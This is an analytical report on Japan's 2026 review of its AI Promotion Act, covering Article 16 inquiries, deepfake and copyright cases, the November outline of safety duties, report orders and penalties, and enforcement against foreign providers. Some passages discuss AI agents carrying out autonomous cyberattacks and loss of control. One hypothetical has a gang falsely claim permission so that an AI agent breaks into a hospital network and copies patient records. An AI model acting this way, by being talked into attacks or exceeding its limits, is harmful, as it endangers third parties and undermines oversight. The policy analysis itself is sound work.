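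Google did publish the general outline. It lists its crawlers and offers a control, Google-Extended, that lets website owners keep their pages out of training. It also argued that a model is not a database and does not store the addresses of the pages it learned from. That doesn't answer the artist's question, which is about the data Google fed into the model. If Google really has no reliable way to look up an address, that is a better reason, but an outsider cannot check this.

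Google gave no date for building such a system, but its refusal probably still satisfies the code because Google gave technical reasons. ABEJA told people to search the part of its training data it had already made public. SB Intuitions, which develops the Sarashina models, published a policy on handling requests and set up a web form for them.

SB Intuitions and Google are both taking part in the code, but the artist can get an answer from SB Intuitions if its records allow one, and cannot get one from Google. These filings show the limits of a voluntary rule more clearly than a list of companies that have not joined would. On 23 October the digital minister, Furukawa, promised to follow up on the filings and update the code as necessary. The government may revise it if companies' responses are inadequate.

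### Voices, faces and election campaigns

Copyright does not protect a person's face or voice. From April to July 2026, a Justice Ministry panel examined how the law treats both. Japan has no statute devoted to them, so courts apply the Civil Code's general rule that a person who wrongfully harms another must pay damages.

The leading case for celebrities is a 2012 Supreme Court ruling on the right of publicity. The right covers uses meant solely to exploit a famous person's power to attract customers, such as selling pictures of a singer, printing her face on merchandise or putting it in an advertisement. The pop duo Pink Lady lost that case because a magazine had used old photographs of them to illustrate an article about dieting. In September 2026, the Tokyo court extended the same right to cover an AI imitation of Kenjiro Tsuda's voice.

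A private person usually has no commercial appeal to exploit, but she can rely on her interest in controlling her own image. Courts ask whether the use went beyond what people should have to tolerate in ordinary social life, and a sexual deepfake of an office worker almost certainly would.

This difference also means that a celebrity can normally claim about what a licence would have cost, whereas the office worker would mainly claim compensation for distress, which is often modest in Japan. Both have to find and sue the person responsible, and neither claim obliges an AI company to answer the Cabinet Office.

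Political parties separately planned to label realistic AI content in election campaigns. Labels can warn voters that a candidate never made the speech in a video, but someone who wants to deceive them has good reason to leave the label off. The government chose to support technology to deal with false content in general, including digital watermarks and tools for checking whether content is genuine.

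### The July plan and the AI Promotion Act

That support is part of the Cabinet Office's *Japan’s Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), dated 14 July, less than seven months after the first plan. The government said it updated the plan early because of the rapid spread of agentic AI, meaning systems that plan a task, carry it out, check the results and adjust.

The government committed to conduct its studies under Article 16 of the AI Promotion Act "in a more agile manner" and to "proactively and continuously review" its rules, including the Act itself. The reason it gave for the review was that technical progress, "such as the emergence of highly capable frontier AI", was making risks more complex and serious. It did not mention penalties in that passage.

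The Act already allowed such a review, so the commitment created no new power. It did turn an open-ended possibility into a continuing task for the Cabinet Office. The plan also covered several of the LDP's other requests from the spring, usually in less specific terms:

| What the LDP wanted | What the government planned in July |
|---|---|
| More active use of Article 16 | More agile studies under Article 16 |
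| Consideration of penalties for ignoring requests | A continuing review of the Act, with no mention of penalties |
| More than twice as many staff in the Cabinet Office's AI policy office | A stronger secretariat, with no staffing target |
| A larger AISI that tests frontier models before release | More technical staff and proactive evaluation of frontier models |

Elsewhere in the plan, the government showed that it did not object in principle to penalties for AI companies. The Diet had amended the data protection law in 2026 to let companies share personal data without the person's consent if the recipients used it only for AI development or similar statistical work. The amendment also created penalties for breaking these conditions. Unlike the LDP's proposed penalty for ignoring requests, these penalties came with a new freedom for companies.

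In the Cabinet Office's draft of 19 June, the government's list of recent problems covered cases that might infringe portrait rights, copyright and other property rights. The July version added "unauthorized use of voice recordings", possibly because the Justice Ministry's panel was finishing its work that month.

For people who suffer such harm, the government promised better public advice services and help for companies setting up complaint procedures. It also planned guidelines with a legal analysis of how using AI can infringe people's rights. These could help a victim decide what to do, but they don't change the rules for companies.

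### From copied characters to cyberattacks

The government still worried about people's rights, but it now gave much more attention to cyberattacks. In the July plan, it warned that agentic AI might find weaknesses in computer systems, plan and carry out attacks on them, and change its methods along the way. In the governance section, it described such threats as already "materializing", with autonomous attacks that discover unknown weaknesses.

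The June draft already contained the warning about autonomous attacks, in the same words. The main change was the name for the technology. In June, the government urged organisations to use "high-performance AI" to find and repair weaknesses, and in July it changed this to "highly capable frontier AI". Both texts are provisional translations, so the English may exaggerate the difference. Still, the newer phrase refers to a small group of the most powerful models, and the government used it when explaining why the Act needed review.

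Loss of control, the only risk for which the study group had found no existing statute, is harder to trace. The government came closest to addressing it in July 2026, when it warned that chains of malfunctions could cause large failures and called for developers to build control functions into their models. But it was more concerned about people using AI to attack others than about AI escaping human control. The possibility that powerful AI might behave unexpectedly became a reason for new rules only in the working group's November outline.

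In discussing these risks, the government named no incident, company or model, and referred only to "cases" that had drawn public attention and to emerging threats. Sora 2, Seedance 2.0 and Grok fit the description of cases involving copyright or people's images. The LDP had been more open about its reasons in the spring, when it cited the spying operation that Anthropic had stopped and the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. Without such examples, readers of the July plan cannot tell which events persuaded officials, or whether better information from a company would have prevented any of them.

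Under a cybersecurity programme called Project YATA-Shield, the government would warn operators of critical infrastructure and begin protective work in fields such as finance before extending it to others. It would also use frontier AI to look for weaknesses in important government systems. AISI would gather information on how well AI models can carry out or prevent attacks. The police and other agencies would prepare for criminals and terrorists who use AI, including to make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons.

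These plans depend on cooperation with AI developers, many of them foreign. The government therefore has a reason to be careful with penalties, which would threaten companies whose best models it wants to use for its defence. A developer that disliked Japanese rules could delay releasing those models in Japan or withhold them.

But there is also a stronger case for requiring developers to answer officials' questions about the new concern than there was with deepfakes or anime. Anyone who sees a copied manga hero can recognise him and complain, but a chatbot's ordinary replies don't show whether the model could break into a power company's network. To find out before an attack, officials would have to test the model or ask the developer for its own test results. Article 16's provision on harm to people's rights is a poor fit because it concerns cases where the harm has already happened.

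The same reasoning is much less help to the picture-book artist or the victims of sexual deepfakes. On 28 October, two days after Google declined to answer individual questions about its training data, the government's working group met to begin discussing changes to the Act.

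## The November 2026 outline of a bill with penalties

Joji Shishido, a law professor at the University of Tokyo, chairs the working group. The Cabinet Office set it up under the AI strategy panel because of growing concern that high-performance AI might put lives in serious danger, through misuse or unexpected behavior. The group had the outline of a bill three weeks after its first meeting.

日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026) lists the law professor Naoto Ikegai and the lawyers Atsushi Okada and Keiji Tonomura among the working group's seven members. These three were among the five volunteers who proposed penalties for frontier developers in 2024. They and a fourth member, Miho Naganuma of the business federation Keidanren, had also sat on the bodies whose report led to a law without penalties, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI戦略会議（第13回）・AI制度研究会（第7回）合同会議 議事要旨*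 (2025). The remaining members are Naoaki Okazaki, who builds language models, and Yosuke Okada, who runs the AI company ABEJA. No organisation of rights holders or deepfake victims has a seat.

The review had support at the top of the government. On 22 October the chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, opened a new council on AI and digital reform. 日本時事新聞 reports that revising the AI Promotion Act was one of the council's five draft topics. On 9 November Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told an AI security conference hosted by the French government that Japan was reviewing the Act and related rules.

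### 28 October: doubts about Article 16

Akihisa Shiozaki, the LDP legislator who had tried Sora 2 a year earlier, opened the first meeting as state minister at the Cabinet Office. He thought it was no longer enough to ask whether to tighten or loosen regulation.

The minutes record the members' comments without names. One comment was that collecting information voluntarily under Article 16 worked in some places but not others, and that it might be time to require certain disclosures by law. Members also noted that the article's provision on harm is written for cases where someone has already been harmed, and asked whether officials could demand a report when harm was only likely. Development was another gap, because laws for particular industries regulate AI close to the point of use and don't cover a developer's experiments with a new model.

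Others did not want the government to use AI law for every problem involving AI, especially where data protection or industry rules already applied. They worried that companies would hold back if they could not tell whether a rule covered them, which was also the study group's main fear in 2025. They added that domestic companies would carry most of the burden if Japan could not enforce the rules abroad.

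Members also suggested considering emergency orders and direct penalties where public safety was at stake. They raised the problem of unknown developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In its later outline, the group rejected direct penalties but left open the questions of emergency orders and unknown developers.

### 11 November: the four boxes

At the second meeting, Cabinet Office officials presented a grid that divides AI by capability and risks by type. It reserves hard law for one of the four boxes.

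| | Specific risks | Other risks |
|---|---|---|
| AI above a certain capability | Strong need for hard law | Existing laws and guidelines |
| All other AI | Existing laws and guidelines | Existing laws and guidelines |

The group later defined the specific risks as misuse of AI for cyberattacks, misuse for terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive (CBRNE) materials and the like, and unexpected behaviour by the AI itself. Each would count only if it seriously disrupted society.

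The hard-law category applies only when both the model and the problem qualify. A leading chatbot that could help someone make a pathogen falls into it. If the same chatbot writes a false story about a neighbour, the story falls under "other risks", and the victim relies on defamation law. A small app that makes fake nude pictures is outside the hard-law category because neither the model nor the problem qualifies.

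The Article 13 guidelines still apply to companies in the other three boxes, as does a separate handbook for AI businesses that the government last updated in March 2026, according to One Asia Lawyers Group's newsletter *日本の AI 法制* (2026).

The officials also distinguished companies that provide AI as a service from the people and organisations that use it. They gave priority to rules for providers because existing industry laws did not cover those companies. Users could mostly remain under criminal law, industry rules and guidelines. For example, a hospital that uses a chatbot to summarise records already has to follow medical and privacy law, whereas the chatbot's developer may have no comparable duty to prevent terrorists from misusing it.

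The first draft of the new rules consisted of a safety duty, reports to the government, recommendations, and orders backed by penalties. Six companies also gave evidence that day, and the members then discussed where to set the capability threshold, which companies to regulate, and what AISI should do.

### 18 November: the outline

The group held its third meeting by circulating papers. According to 日本時事新聞, the resulting outline starts from the position that regulating AI development or use as such would be inappropriate. Japan would keep its policy of promoting AI, and existing laws and guidelines would continue to cover most risks. New duties would apply only where those laws could not handle an unknown risk, or where harm on an unprecedented scale was becoming possible.

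The group listed five things for the law to contain:

| Subject | What the law would provide |
|---|---|
| Safety | A duty on AI service providers to take measures against the risks of their AI |
| Information | A duty to report serious harm, and a power for the state to issue report orders |
| Correction | Powers to recommend safety measures and to order them |
| Penalties | Punishment for breaking the reporting duty or disobeying an order |
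| AISI | A wider role for the institute, which already evaluates models |

A duty to report serious harm would give officials the early warning that the LDP's proposal lacked, and report orders would then let them ask for details. The group thought the government had to be able to gather facts quickly when serious harm had occurred or was likely. This ability would also close the gap members had noticed in Article 16.

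The outline describes the safety duty only in general terms. A later Kyodo story, relayed by IT之家, gave more detail. Providers would have to make their AI refuse questions about cyberattack methods, biological weapons production and other matters related to terrorism. They would also have to keep it from exceeding its limits, for example by unexpectedly breaking into another company's servers.

Requiring models to refuse every such question would be crude, because network administrators need to know how attacks work to stop them. But attackers can pretend to be administrators, and no provider can guarantee that its model never answers a dangerous question. A workable duty would therefore have to be based on the care a provider takes.

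The penalties would be indirect, so a provider with poor safeguards would have a chance to correct them before it risked punishment.

It is still unclear what would trigger a penalty. When the group explained indirect penalties, it referred to companies that ignore a recommendation, but its list of items attaches penalties to orders. In Kyodo's account, companies would be penalized only for disobeying an order, as is usual in Japan.

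The outline also leaves unclear whether a company could be punished for failing to report an incident that officials had not asked about. The list includes penalties for breaking the "reporting duty", which covers reporting serious harm as well as answering report orders. On a literal reading, a company could commit an offence by keeping quiet about an incident before any official had written to it. The group's explanation of indirect penalties, which assumes that officials have already asked for something, suggests otherwise. This matters because a company is most tempted to stay silent when nobody else knows what happened.

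### The companies that did not cooperate

The group also wrote in the outline that the government had carried out inquiries under Article 16 and that some businesses had not cooperated. The LDP had not offered this evidence in the spring. The group did not name the businesses or the inquiries.

This is the government's clearest public acknowledgement that companies had declined to help, and it supports the basic case for a report order. But it is only one sentence, and the seriousness of the problem depends on how many requests were made. Two refusals out of five would be a serious problem, but if there were several hundred requests, a reminder letter might be enough. The reasons also matter, because ignoring the Cabinet Office altogether is different from answering most questions and withholding a trade secret.

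It would be natural to think of X and the Grok inquiry, but nothing in the outline identifies X.

The proposed law is also poorly matched to the refusals. Article 16 provides for inquiries into cases where AI has harmed people's rights, and the best-known cases of 2025 and 2026 involved sexual deepfakes and copied characters. If the companies refused to answer questions about such cases, the new report orders would not have helped, because they would cover cyberattacks, CBRNE terrorism and similar dangers. In that case, the group would have used one problem to justify powers over a different one. Officials could settle this by publishing the subject of each failed inquiry, even without naming the companies.

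### Which providers would have duties

The group proposed that the new duties apply to a provider only if its AI is capable of playing a central part in causing serious harm and people in Japan use the service to a certain extent. The group would consider exempting AI designed for a narrow purpose if its specifications made it low-risk, so the provider of a very accurate system for reading X-rays might have no new duties.

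The group says that foreign services that meet both tests "naturally" belong under the law. *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* suggests that the drafters had OpenAI and Anthropic in mind.

Use in Japan is a sensible test of whether a foreign company should know about a Japanese law, but a less reliable measure of danger. An attacker needs only one account, and a criminal abroad could attack a Japanese bank with a model that almost nobody in Japan uses. Under the outline, that model's provider might have no duty to report anything to the Japanese government. A low usage threshold would reduce this gap but cover more small companies.

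Many companies sell products that run on another company's model. For example, a business in Osaka might build an IT help desk on an American chatbot. The group thought the American provider should take the safety measures, because it controls the model. The group was cautious about giving the same duties to a company that only adds AI to its product when the law already secures that AI's safety.

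That spares the Osaka business from testing a model it cannot change. But the business may hold records that the American provider lacks, such as the name of the customer who misused the help desk. If report orders apply only to the provider, officials would have to ask the Osaka business for them under Article 16, and it could decline. A narrow duty to keep and hand over these records would close most of this gap and burden the business less than a full safety duty.

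### The unsettled capability threshold

The group has not decided how capable a model must be. For comparison, officials showed members two foreign thresholds based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model.

| Law | Training compute | Legal effect of reaching it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations | The law presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk |
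| California and other US state laws | 10²⁶ operations | The model can count as a frontier model |

The Californian threshold is ten times the European one. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would exceed only the European threshold. If Japan adopted either, developers could at least tell in advance whether they met it, and they would not need a separate calculation for Japan.

However, training compute is a poor guide to what a model can do, and the study group had recognised this before the Diet passed the Act. At the October meeting, members expected the compute needed for a given level of capability to keep falling and suggested measuring capabilities as well.

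Capability tests would measure the danger more directly. Officials could test, for example, whether a model can find an unknown flaw in a realistic computer network and exploit it without human help. But a company might not learn that the law applies to it until after the test. Results also depend on how hard the testers try, and a model can do much better with good software tools.

The state could combine the two methods, using compute to select models for AISI to examine and tests to determine which of them need the full set of duties. It would also need a way to examine a model that was trained with little compute but turned out to be unusually capable. This system would depend on AISI's staff, which is one reason to include the institute's wider role in the bill.

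### What the companies asked for

The six companies at the November hearing were NTT, Sakana AI and SB Intuitions from Japan, and Anthropic Japan, Google and OpenAI Japan. The Cabinet Office asked them how they saw AI's risks, what they were doing about those risks and what rules they thought necessary. It did not release the papers from OpenAI Japan and Sakana AI, so the public cannot see what OpenAI, which makes Sora 2, wants from the law.

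Anthropic went furthest in supporting regulation. It called voluntary efforts by developers insufficient and favoured clear rules, with government oversight, for the developers of the most advanced models. Google warned against a rigid approach and against duties that apply before a company releases its AI. SB Intuitions was mainly concerned about fairness between Japanese and foreign providers. The outline gave each of them something:

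| Request | Company | Result in the outline |
|---|---|---|
| Binding rules only for the most advanced developers | Anthropic | Mostly met |
| Legally required risk reports every six months | Anthropic | Not among the listed duties |
| One evaluation and one report that several countries accept | Anthropic | A general aim of matching foreign rules |
| No duties before release | Google | Undecided, since the group did not fix when the safety duty begins |
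| Incident reports only for cases such as serious harm that has actually occurred in Japan | Google | Partly met, but officials could also seek information when harm is likely |
| No duplication of existing reports on cyber incidents | Google | Accepted as an aim |
| Reports limited to what is necessary, with care for trade secrets | SB Intuitions | Accepted as an aim |
| Equal rules for services provided from abroad | SB Intuitions | Accepted in principle |

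Anthropic also wanted its reports to the Hiroshima AI Process to count towards any legal reporting duty. A company that already writes risk reports loses little if the law requires them, and it gains if competitors have to write them too. This interest does not make the proposal wrong, because officials would learn about a model's dangerous abilities from regular reports before an incident. The outline relies mostly on reports made after something has happened or when officials have reason to ask.

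Google's strongest point was that safety standards should apply to companies regardless of their size, their home country, or whether they publish their models' weights. The group has not answered the point about open weights. Its rules cover companies that provide AI as a service, but someone who runs a downloaded model on a private computer may have no provider.

### 27 November: reported fines and prison terms

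Shiozaki spoke at another meeting of the working group on Friday 27 November, the day Jiji Press reported the outline of the bill. The main elements were the same as the previous week's.

Faisal (2026), in *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth*, reports much more specific terms:

| Reported measure | Who would face it |
|---|---|
| Fine of up to ¥100 million (about $628,000) | A business that disobeys an order |
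| Up to one year in prison | An individual who violates the rules |
| Penalty of unstated size | A company that submits a false report |
| Publication of its name | A company that does not comply with a recommendation or order |
| On-site inspection | A company whose safeguards appear inadequate |

These terms may be unreliable. Faisal, who writes for a Pakistani technology site, gives no source for the amounts. Neither Jiji Press nor Kyodo mentions a figure or a prison term, and the 18 November outline did not specify either.

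The two maximum penalties are still plausible. Since 2020, Japan's data protection law has set the same maximums for disobeying the regulator's orders: a year in prison for the individual responsible and a ¥100 million fine for the company. Drafters often borrow penalties from existing statutes. If they did so for this bill, the prison term would probably apply to a manager or employee who deliberately defied an order, not to an engineer whose safeguard failed. Faisal does not specify which violations could lead to prison.

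An inspection would let officials gather evidence by looking at records in an office in Japan instead of relying on a written answer. It is not a punishment, though companies may fear it more than a fine. Publishing names would give the state a sanction that commentators have often wrongly thought the present Act already includes.

Faisal also reports that the state would designate "specified service providers" based on their number of users and the performance of their products. AISI would carry out the technical assessments. Designation would remove much of the uncertainty that worried members in October, because a company would know from an official notice that it had duties. But designation would take time, and a new model can gain millions of users in weeks.

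### A model used in a cyberattack

In a hypothetical case, a foreign company's AI agent is popular in Japan and the state has designated its provider. A gang tells the agent that it has permission to test the security of a hospital group in Nagoya. The agent finds a flaw, breaks in and copies patient records, and the hospitals have to cancel operations.

The provider should already have taken precautions. Faisal mentions duties to verify users and refuse requests that amount to cyberattacks. If the provider accepted the gang's story without any check, it may have neglected its safety duty, but it would not owe a fine for that alone.

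The provider would have to report the incident once it knew that its agent had caused serious harm, but it might not know, since the hospitals would notice the break-in first and might not realise that the gang had used AI. If the police found traces of the agent, officials could issue a report order requiring the provider to say which accounts the gang had used, what the agent had done and why the safeguards had failed. The provider could ignore those questions under the present Act, but the new law would penalise it for refusing to answer and, according to Faisal, for answering falsely.

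AISI could then test whether the same story still worked on the agent. If it did, officials could recommend that the provider ask for proof of permission before the agent attacks any network. The provider would face no penalty if it made the change. If it ignored the recommendation, it would receive an order, and it would risk the large fine only if it defied that order.

The police would pursue the gang under existing criminal law, and the hospitals could sue. Neither the hospitals nor ordinary users of the agent would have new duties.

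The weak point is speed, because an agent could attack ten more hospitals while officials wait to see whether the provider follows a recommendation. A responsible provider would close the gang's accounts within hours without legal pressure. If a provider did not, the state would need the emergency order that members mentioned in October, which the outline does not expressly provide for.

The outcome would also be different if the gang had downloaded an open-weight model and run it on its own computers. There would be no account to close and perhaps no service provider to question. The developer might be able to explain the model's abilities, but it could not recall copies that had already been downloaded.

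### A service that keeps producing copied characters

Suppose a foreign video generator produces thousands of clips a week of the manga hero from the earlier example. The manga's publisher complains to the Cabinet Office, which asks the company how its filters work and what it has done about the clips, but the company does not reply.

The LDP had this kind of case in mind in the spring, but under the November outline the government could not penalize the company for staying silent. Copyright infringement is not one of the specific risks, and a video generator that cannot help with cyberattacks or weapons would probably not meet the capability test either. Officials would still be making their requests under Article 16, and none of the outline's five items is a penalty for refusing one.

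It would make little difference if the company also sold a powerful chatbot. The state might designate the company because of the chatbot and could demand reports about cyberattacks. Those powers would be meant to control the specific risks, so they would not cover a question about the manga hero. Drafters could let report orders cover any harm from a designated company's AI, but that would contradict the group's decision to leave problems in particular fields to existing law.

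Someone might argue that the clips count as "unexpected behaviour", especially if the generator drew the hero without being asked. But the outline requires serious disruption to society, which even a very large number of copied cartoons would hardly cause. Sexual deepfakes made on a mass scale would come closer, because they could harm thousands of people at once. The group's wording about cyberattacks and CBRNE terrorism "and the like" could also be read a little more broadly. Still, users would be making the images deliberately, and the group treated harm of that kind as a matter for other laws.

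The publisher would therefore have the same options as before, such as a lawsuit or a question under the voluntary Principles Code.

### How much of the LDP's request survives

The outline preserves the LDP's method while changing most of the situations in which the state could use it.

| The LDP's position in spring 2026 | The November outline |
|---|---|
| Consider penalties for companies that ignore Article 16 requests | Penalties under separate new powers |
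| Deepfakes and copyright among the main problems | Existing laws and guidelines |
| Faster information in emergencies | Incident reports and report orders for the specific risks |
| Study safety reports from providers of AI important to society | No regular reports listed |
| A larger AISI | A wider role, with no staffing figure |

The government's outline goes further than the LDP's proposal in some respects. It would give companies a safety duty and allow binding orders to change their products, while the LDP's proposed penalties mainly concerned answering requests. The outline's structure of selected developers, reports and orders is closer to the volunteers' 2024 draft than to the April recommendation.

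The idea of the bad-faith operator also remains in the press accounts. Kyodo's first report on the plan, relayed by IT之家, describes the orders as a way to deal with malicious companies that refuse to discuss a problem with the government. By then, those problems were attacks and loss of control.

The narrower scope makes sense for two reasons. Copyright law already forbids the manga clips, but no industry law requires a chatbot's provider to guard against bioweapons. A short list of risks is also easier for companies to understand than a duty to answer every official letter about AI.

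But existing law is of limited use to rights holders who lack the facts. The group accepted that voluntary inquiries sometimes fail but kept them voluntary for deepfakes and copyright. It could have proposed a report order for serious and repeated violations of people's rights without adding a safety duty or regulating small companies generally. The published outline does not explain why the group chose not to.

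### Timetable

The government plans to publish its overall reform by the end of 2026, but the timetable for the bill is less definite. Kihara's council is due to produce an interim summary in December, with details of stronger AI governance to follow after the New Year. Jiji Press reports only that the government wants to finish the bill early. Faisal expects the bill to go to the ordinary Diet session of 2027, which usually opens in January.

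In news from early December about a different project, *Japan plant umfassende Gesetzesreformen für den Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the government will review more than 16,000 laws and other rules to make it easier to use AI. Officials are therefore looking for obstacles to remove while drafting new duties for the most powerful models.

The government still has to settle the capability threshold, the required number of users and the start of the safety duty. When the LDP reviews the bill, it can ask again for penalties that cover deepfakes and anime.

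## Whether the penalties could bind foreign AI companies

Faisal says the amended Act would cover OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese developer DeepSeek if enough people in Japan use their services. The companies behind Sora 2, Seedance 2.0 and Grok are also foreign. A penalty that worked only against Japanese companies would therefore miss most of the services that led politicians to call for penalties.

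### The size of the fine

Faisal puts the maximum fine for disobeying an order at ¥100 million, or about $628,000. If OpenAI's revenue were about $50 billion a year, or $95,000 a minute, the company would take in that much in under seven minutes.

A fixed maximum penalty is a much greater burden on a small company. A Japanese developer with revenue of ¥2 billion a year would take about 18 days to bring in that amount.

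The penalty for refusing to answer questions could be far lower than ¥100 million, though Faisal gives no figure for it. Japan's data protection law has the same top penalties as those he reports, but its maximum fine for refusing to report is only ¥500,000. If the drafters copied that fine too, ignoring a report order would cost OpenAI about two seconds of revenue. The LDP was mainly concerned about companies that do not answer, so this fine matters more to its proposal than the ¥100 million one.

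日本時事新聞 reports that officials gave the working group the European and Californian maximum penalties for comparison. The last column below applies the same sum to each law.

| Law | Conduct | Maximum | Time OpenAI needs to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Breaking the rules or not answering a formal information request | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 11 days |
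| California's frontier AI law | Failing to report a serious incident, for example | $1 million per violation | Under 11 minutes |
| Japan's planned bill, as Faisal reports it | Disobeying an order | ¥100 million | Under 7 minutes |
| Japan's data protection law | Disobeying an order | ¥100 million | Under 7 minutes |
| Japan's data protection law | Refusing to report | ¥500,000 | 2 seconds |

The EU treats failing to answer its regulators as seriously as breaking its safety rules. The European Commission can fine a provider that ignores a formal request for information, gives a misleading answer or refuses to let officials evaluate its model. Under the timetable in the EU AI Act as adopted, the Commission gained this power on 2 August 2026, a year after the providers' duties took effect. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with those duties. Because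 the power is so new, there is little experience of how the Commission will use it.

California's maximum fine is close to Japan's, but the state can collect it much more easily because several leading developers have their headquarters there and the state's attorney general can sue them in local courts. A small fine from California may therefore be a more credible threat than a larger one from Japan.

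### How often Japan penalises companies

The Information Distribution Platform Act, which covers removal requests for harmful posts, has the same structure as the planned bill. The communications minister can demand a report from a large platform, recommend changes and then issue an order. A company that disobeys the order can be fined up to ¥100 million, but the fine for refusing to report is far smaller. The law took effect in April 2025, and there appear to be no publicly known fines against foreign platforms under it.

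The data protection law has a longer record. Its regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, usually ends a case with guidance. It issued its first orders in July 2020, against two obscure websites that published personal details of people who had gone bankrupt. In January 2023 it filed a criminal complaint against the operator of a similar website who had ignored an order. None of these websites was run by a large technology company.

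Penalties may be rare because the threat of them works and most companies comply before regulators issue an order. Regulators may also avoid orders because they take so much effort. The number of fines is consistent with either explanation. Because fines are rare, though, a foreign company would probably have little reason to expect one soon after missing a deadline.

The Diet took a different approach when it amended the data protection law in 2026. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the bill let the Commission impose an administrative fine equal to the amount a business received in connection with certain violations. The fine does not apply if the business took reasonable care or if the violation affected 1,000 people or fewer. The amendments take effect within two years of promulgation.

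Basing a penalty on the money gained from a violation suits a company that sells a customer list to fraudsters, because officials can see what it was paid. It would not work well for an AI provider that ignores a question about a cyberattack, since the provider receives no identifiable payment for staying silent. A percentage of sales would work better. Japan's law on smartphone software already lets the Japan Fair Trade Commission charge Apple or Google 20% of the relevant sales for certain violations. Lawmakers could therefore set a much larger penalty for AI companies without inventing a new kind of fine.

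### Orders, indictments and offices abroad

Suppose the provider of the AI agent in the Nagoya hospital attack has no office in Japan. It ignores the report order, then a recommendation, and finally an order to check that customers have permission before its agent attacks a network.

Officials first have to deliver the order. Governments generally treat delivering a binding order abroad as an official act that needs the other country's consent, so Japan may have to send it through a consulate. The provider could also authorise a lawyer in Tokyo to accept it. When neither works, some Japanese statutes allow officials to post a public notice. The data protection regulator did this in 2020 because it could not find the operators of the bankruptcy websites.

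A public notice can make an order valid, but fines for disobeying such orders are usually criminal penalties in Japan, so prosecutors have to indict the company. Under the Code of Criminal Procedure, an indictment lapses if the court cannot serve it within two months, and a public notice does not count as service. A provider with nobody in Japan to accept the papers might therefore never face trial. Even if a Japanese court convicted it, American courts would not normally enforce a foreign criminal fine.

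An administrative fine would avoid a trial, but Japan would still need to find money or property within its reach to collect it. For foreign companies, the kind of penalty may matter as much as the amount. The volunteers' 2024 draft mentioned both kinds.

A representative in Japan would solve much of the delivery problem. The Companies Act already requires foreign companies that do continuous business in Japan to register and to appoint a representative who lives there, but many technology companies ignored this requirement for years. In 2022 the government pressed 48 of them to register, and the Justice Ministry asked a court to penalise some that had not. Google, Meta and Twitter registered that year. The maximum penalty was only ¥1 million, so these companies evidently had reasons to comply other than avoiding it.

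Officials cannot always bind a foreign AI company through its Japanese subsidiary. OpenAI Japan and Anthropic Japan both gave evidence to the working group, but a subsidiary is legally separate from its parent and may hold few technical records. If the American parent runs the service, officials need to address the order to the parent. The bill could require every designated provider to appoint a representative with authority to receive orders, but the outline's five items do not include this requirement.

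Inspections are harder to extend abroad. Officials could search an office in Tokyo but would need the consent of the United States to inspect one in San Francisco. The Tokyo office might hold sales contracts but little about the agent's safeguards. Officials could more practically demand copies of specific records and penalise the provider for withholding them. AISI could also test the agent from Japan through an ordinary account, but this would show only how the agent behaves now, not what it did for the gang.

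China's Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign law enforcement authorities without the Chinese government's approval. A Japanese order to report could therefore force DeepSeek to break either Japanese or Chinese law. If the fine for refusing to report were as low as ¥500,000, DeepSeek would have little reason to break Chinese law instead.

### Models with public weights

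According to 日本時事新聞, the working group's members recognised in October that some open-weight models have no known developer. For example, someone using a pseudonym might download a public model, remove its safeguards and upload the altered copy. Officials would have nobody to send an order to, and fining the original developer would not remove the copy.

A model can still fall under the law after its weights are published. If a company in Fukuoka runs an altered version on its own servers and sells access, it is providing an AI service. The state could regulate it in the same way as OpenAI if it met the tests for capability and use in Japan. The company would then be responsible for safeguards on a model it had not built, and it would be easier to fine than the anonymous person who had weakened them.

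According to a late November Kyodo story relayed by IT之家, the planned penalties would not apply to users, so the police would have to rely on ordinary criminal law if a gang runs the model privately.

According to Baker McKenzie, the 2026 data protection bill would let the regulator require third parties that facilitate a violation, such as an IT company that provides services to the offender, to take measures to stop it. A similar power over AI could be a partial answer, because the regulator could order a cloud company in Japan to act when the AI provider was abroad or unknown. The power would need narrow limits, because a cloud company usually cannot tell what each customer is doing, and cutting off a customer can also stop lawful work.

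### How regulators have dealt with foreign companies

In June 2023, Japan's data protection regulator warned OpenAI not to collect sensitive personal information for training without consent, and asked it to explain in Japanese how it used people's data. The regulator issued only a warning, although an amendment that took effect in 2022 had given it clear powers to demand reports from foreign businesses and give them orders. Japanese officials may well treat AI providers the same way after the new bill passes, using orders only as a last resort.

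The Japan Fair Trade Commission went further with Google in April 2025, ordering it to stop using contract terms that favoured its own search service on Android phones. This was the commission's first such order against one of the American technology giants. Google has many staff, customers and advertisers in Japan, so ignoring an order would hurt its business there whatever the fine.

In October 2025, Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 for not answering its information requests, plus a further charge for each day it did not respond. 4chan refused to pay, still did not provide the information, and sued Ofcom in an American court. 4chan is close to the LDP's idea of a bad-faith operator.

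Restricting a service has sometimes worked better. When Italy's privacy regulator questioned DeepSeek in January 2025, the company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The regulator then ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data. In South Korea, DeepSeek appointed a local representative and suspended new downloads of its app in February while it corrected its privacy practices. Complying allowed the company to regain full access to the South Korean market, and downloads resumed in April.

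Japan would find it difficult to block a service outright. Its constitution protects the secrecy of communications, and in 2018 critics cited that protection as one of their main objections to a government plan to block manga piracy websites. Under the new bill, officials might be able to order a provider to suspend a dangerous service, but the provider would have to carry out the order. The outline does not mention blocking or removal from app stores.

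### Burdens on Japanese companies and investors

Weak enforcement abroad would leave domestic companies with most of the burden, as SB Intuitions and members of the working group had warned. A Japanese developer would have to pay for tests, records and lawyers, while a competitor without a Japanese office could ignore the orders and save that money.

The objection is sound, but its importance depends on the capability threshold. If it covers only the most powerful models, few Japanese developers will have the new duties. A lower threshold would cover more of them, and unequal enforcement would put them at a greater disadvantage.

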